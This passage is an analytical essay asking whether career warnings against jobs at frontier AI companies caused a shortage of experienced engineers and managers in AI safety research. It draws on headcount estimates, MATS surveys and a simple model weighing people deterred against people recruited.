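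A member of Anthropic's interpretability team said that research engineers were even more important than the report suggested. The team's recent paper on finding interpretable features inside a full-sized Claude model was possible only because engineers had first solved some very hard problems. A shortage of such engineers is what we would expect if the advice had left safety researchers short of expertise.

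However, employers nearly always want more experienced staff than they can find. One reader thought asking organisations how many original thinkers they need was a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. MATS asked about hiring and did not test researchers' skills. A better measure would compare the skills of safety researchers with those of capabilities researchers who started at the same time, but nobody seems to have done this.

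Headcounts roughly indicate how many safety researchers work where they could gain expertise relevant to frontier AI. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 600 full-time-equivalent people worked on technical safety, up from about 300 in 2022.

| Employer | Estimated full-time technical safety staff, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 |
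| OpenAI | 15 |
| Meta | 5 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 50 |
| METR | 31 |
| All others | about 430 |

By this count, only about 15% of technical safety researchers worked at the four companies. But McAleese was guessing from team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, and counted only teams that worked on safety full-time. Readers were surprised at the low figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one thought DeepMind's team had more than 40 people. Another noticed that McAleese kept finding people who had already been in the field for years, and worked out that the total was probably 50 to 100% too low. If the count missed 300 people and all of them worked at the four companies, the companies' share would be 43%. The count also leaves out any experience people gained at a company before moving elsewhere.

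The field might be short of people simply because AI companies are growing faster than it is. McAleese estimated that technical safety staff were increasing by 21% a year, while a reader estimated that capabilities staff were growing by 30 to 40%. If capabilities staff grew by 35% a year, the number of safety researchers per capabilities researcher would halve in a little over six years, even if every safety researcher were fully trained.

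### Management and other skills

By late 2025 the most common complaint was a lack of senior people to supervise newcomers, and there had been signs of it earlier. In the 2024 interviews, organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted managers and good communicators more than they wanted experimental researchers. Anthropic's interpretability team considered managers its most important hires and expected a shortage of them to limit its growth. One contributor to the MATS report estimated that each new manager lets an organisation take on five to ten more researchers.

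Ryan Kidd of MATS told the podcast Into AI Safety that finding such people was the easiest way to strengthen the field. Some employers wanted other skills. Ought's *AI Safety Needs Great Product Builders* (2022) answered Jones's appeal by arguing that AI safety also needed designers, product managers, web developers and founders. The field may have been slow to value skills outside research. When AE Studio asked alignment researchers and effective altruists what their communities valued, both groups overestimated the importance of high intelligence and underestimated that of hard work, collaboration and getting on with people.

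People can learn to manage in almost any industry, so warnings about frontier AI companies can't explain much of a general shortage of managers. But Anthropic's interpretability team wanted managers who had worked in research or engineering. An engineer who joined a frontier AI company in 2019 could have had five years' experience by the time of the interviews, and might have been ready to lead a safety team. If the warnings kept such engineers away, they made the shortage of technical managers slightly worse as well.

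### How Jones explained the shortage of engineers

In a comment on Jones's *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* (2021), a reader was surprised that Anthropic had trouble finding engineers, since most people at effective altruist meetups in Boston and the San Francisco Bay Area seemed to be software engineers. Jones thought there were three reasons: people didn't know that safety organisations needed engineers, those who were interested often had the wrong skills, and Anthropic was looking for "very, very good software engineers".

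None of these reasons involves fear of speeding up AI. The missing skills were in numerical computing and distributed systems, in which many machines work on one task, and Jones said they were "not particularly ML". Engineers can learn distributed systems at most large internet companies, and the forum warnings were not about ordinary jobs there. Lack of awareness also seems a likely cause, since one reader told a few friends about the post and one of them decided to apply.

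A recruiter may not notice people who stay away on principle, because they don't apply. Some readers of the post were thinking about acceleration. One questioned why it mentioned Cohere, whose fundraising seemed to that reader more likely to increase risk than reduce it. That objection was about one employer, though, and nobody in the discussion objected to engineers joining Anthropic.

The timing is also evidence against the warnings being the main cause. Jones wrote about the shortage in November 2021, almost three years before 80,000 Hours advised against most company jobs. Forum users disagree about how common warnings already were in 2021, so they may have contributed to the shortage at that time. They could have contributed more to the shortages that MATS found in 2024 and 2025, but the field had changed a good deal by then.

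### Theory, jobs, pay and computing power

One change was the move from theory to experiments. Before GPT-3, few people working on AI safety had a reason to learn how to run large software projects, and Jones wrote that this lack of investment in engineering showed in Anthropic's recruitment. A field that had just begun to do experiments would have been short of experimental skills even without the career advice.

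Theory also kept attracting newcomers after employers had lost interest in it. In 2024 MATS concluded that the field was probably drawing in too many inexperienced people who hoped to contribute big ideas. A year later, only about a dozen of the 600 people McAleese counted worked at organisations listed under theory or the foundations of agency.

This explanation is hard to separate from the warnings, because both came partly from the same people. Soares of MIRI, for example, favoured conceptual work and also asked people to stop advancing capabilities. A student who admired MIRI in 2018 might have neglected engineering for either reason. The warnings may also have made theory more popular, since theory is the safest choice for someone who wants to be sure they aren't speeding up AI.

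Another explanation is that there were too few jobs. Only about 300 people worked in technical safety research in 2022, so if even a few organisations stopped hiring, many qualified applicants would have been unable to find a job in the field. Interviewees told MATS in 2025 that some large organisations could have supervised more people but weren't allowed to add posts. Employers also relied heavily on having worked with a candidate or on references from researchers they trusted, which made it harder for skilled outsiders to get hired.

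Experienced people from other professions want to join the field. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were making serious efforts to move into AI safety and seven people on the employers' side. It concludes that the field's calls for people from other professions had worked. The field can still lack frontier-relevant expertise when it has too many applicants, because most of them may never have trained a large model. But if organisations can't take on the experienced people who already want to join, a few more engineers from frontier AI companies might not all have found jobs either.

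Pay probably matters more for experienced engineers than for newcomers. In the MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, when the summer 2023 programme paid $4,800 a month. An engineer with three years at a frontier AI company would give up much more pay, and MATS found that the smallest safety organisations were generally short of money. They might have trouble hiring her even if she had ignored the advice against working at labs and gained the right experience. No survey shows how often this happens.

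People outside the companies would have lacked some expertise even without the warnings, because they can't afford the computing power to train the largest models. But this also means that following the warnings does more harm to engineers' skills than it would if they could learn the same things at a university.

### How large the effect could be

The warnings could have left safety research short of expertise even if they put off few people. Suppose that 200 people who could have got capabilities jobs at frontier AI companies heard the warnings, that a fifth of them stayed away as a result, and that half of those would later have moved to safety research. Safety research would then have lost 20 people, about 7% of its size in 2022. If ten of the 20 would by now be managing teams, and each could have made room for five to ten researchers, the field would also have lost 50 to 100 positions,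 provided it had the money for them. These numbers are invented, but none is absurd. Losing even a few people in this way could contribute to today's shortage of supervisors.

The same calculation has to include the people whom career advice sent to the companies. Let *A* be the number who stayed away because of advice and *J* the number who took a capabilities job because of it, and let *a* and *j* be the shares of each group who would end up in safety research. The net gain in experienced safety researchers is

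*jJ* − *aA*.

In the example, *A* is 40 and *a* is 0.5. If *j* is also 0.5, the field gains overall once advice has persuaded more than 40 people to take such jobs. 80,000 Hours might have persuaded that many by itself, since it has advised thousands of people and listed these jobs for years.

The two shares are probably not equal, though. The people who stayed away were presumably more worried about AI than those who joined, so a larger share of them would have gone on to safety research. If only a quarter of those who joined do so, advisers had to persuade 80 people to join to make up for the 40 who stayed away.
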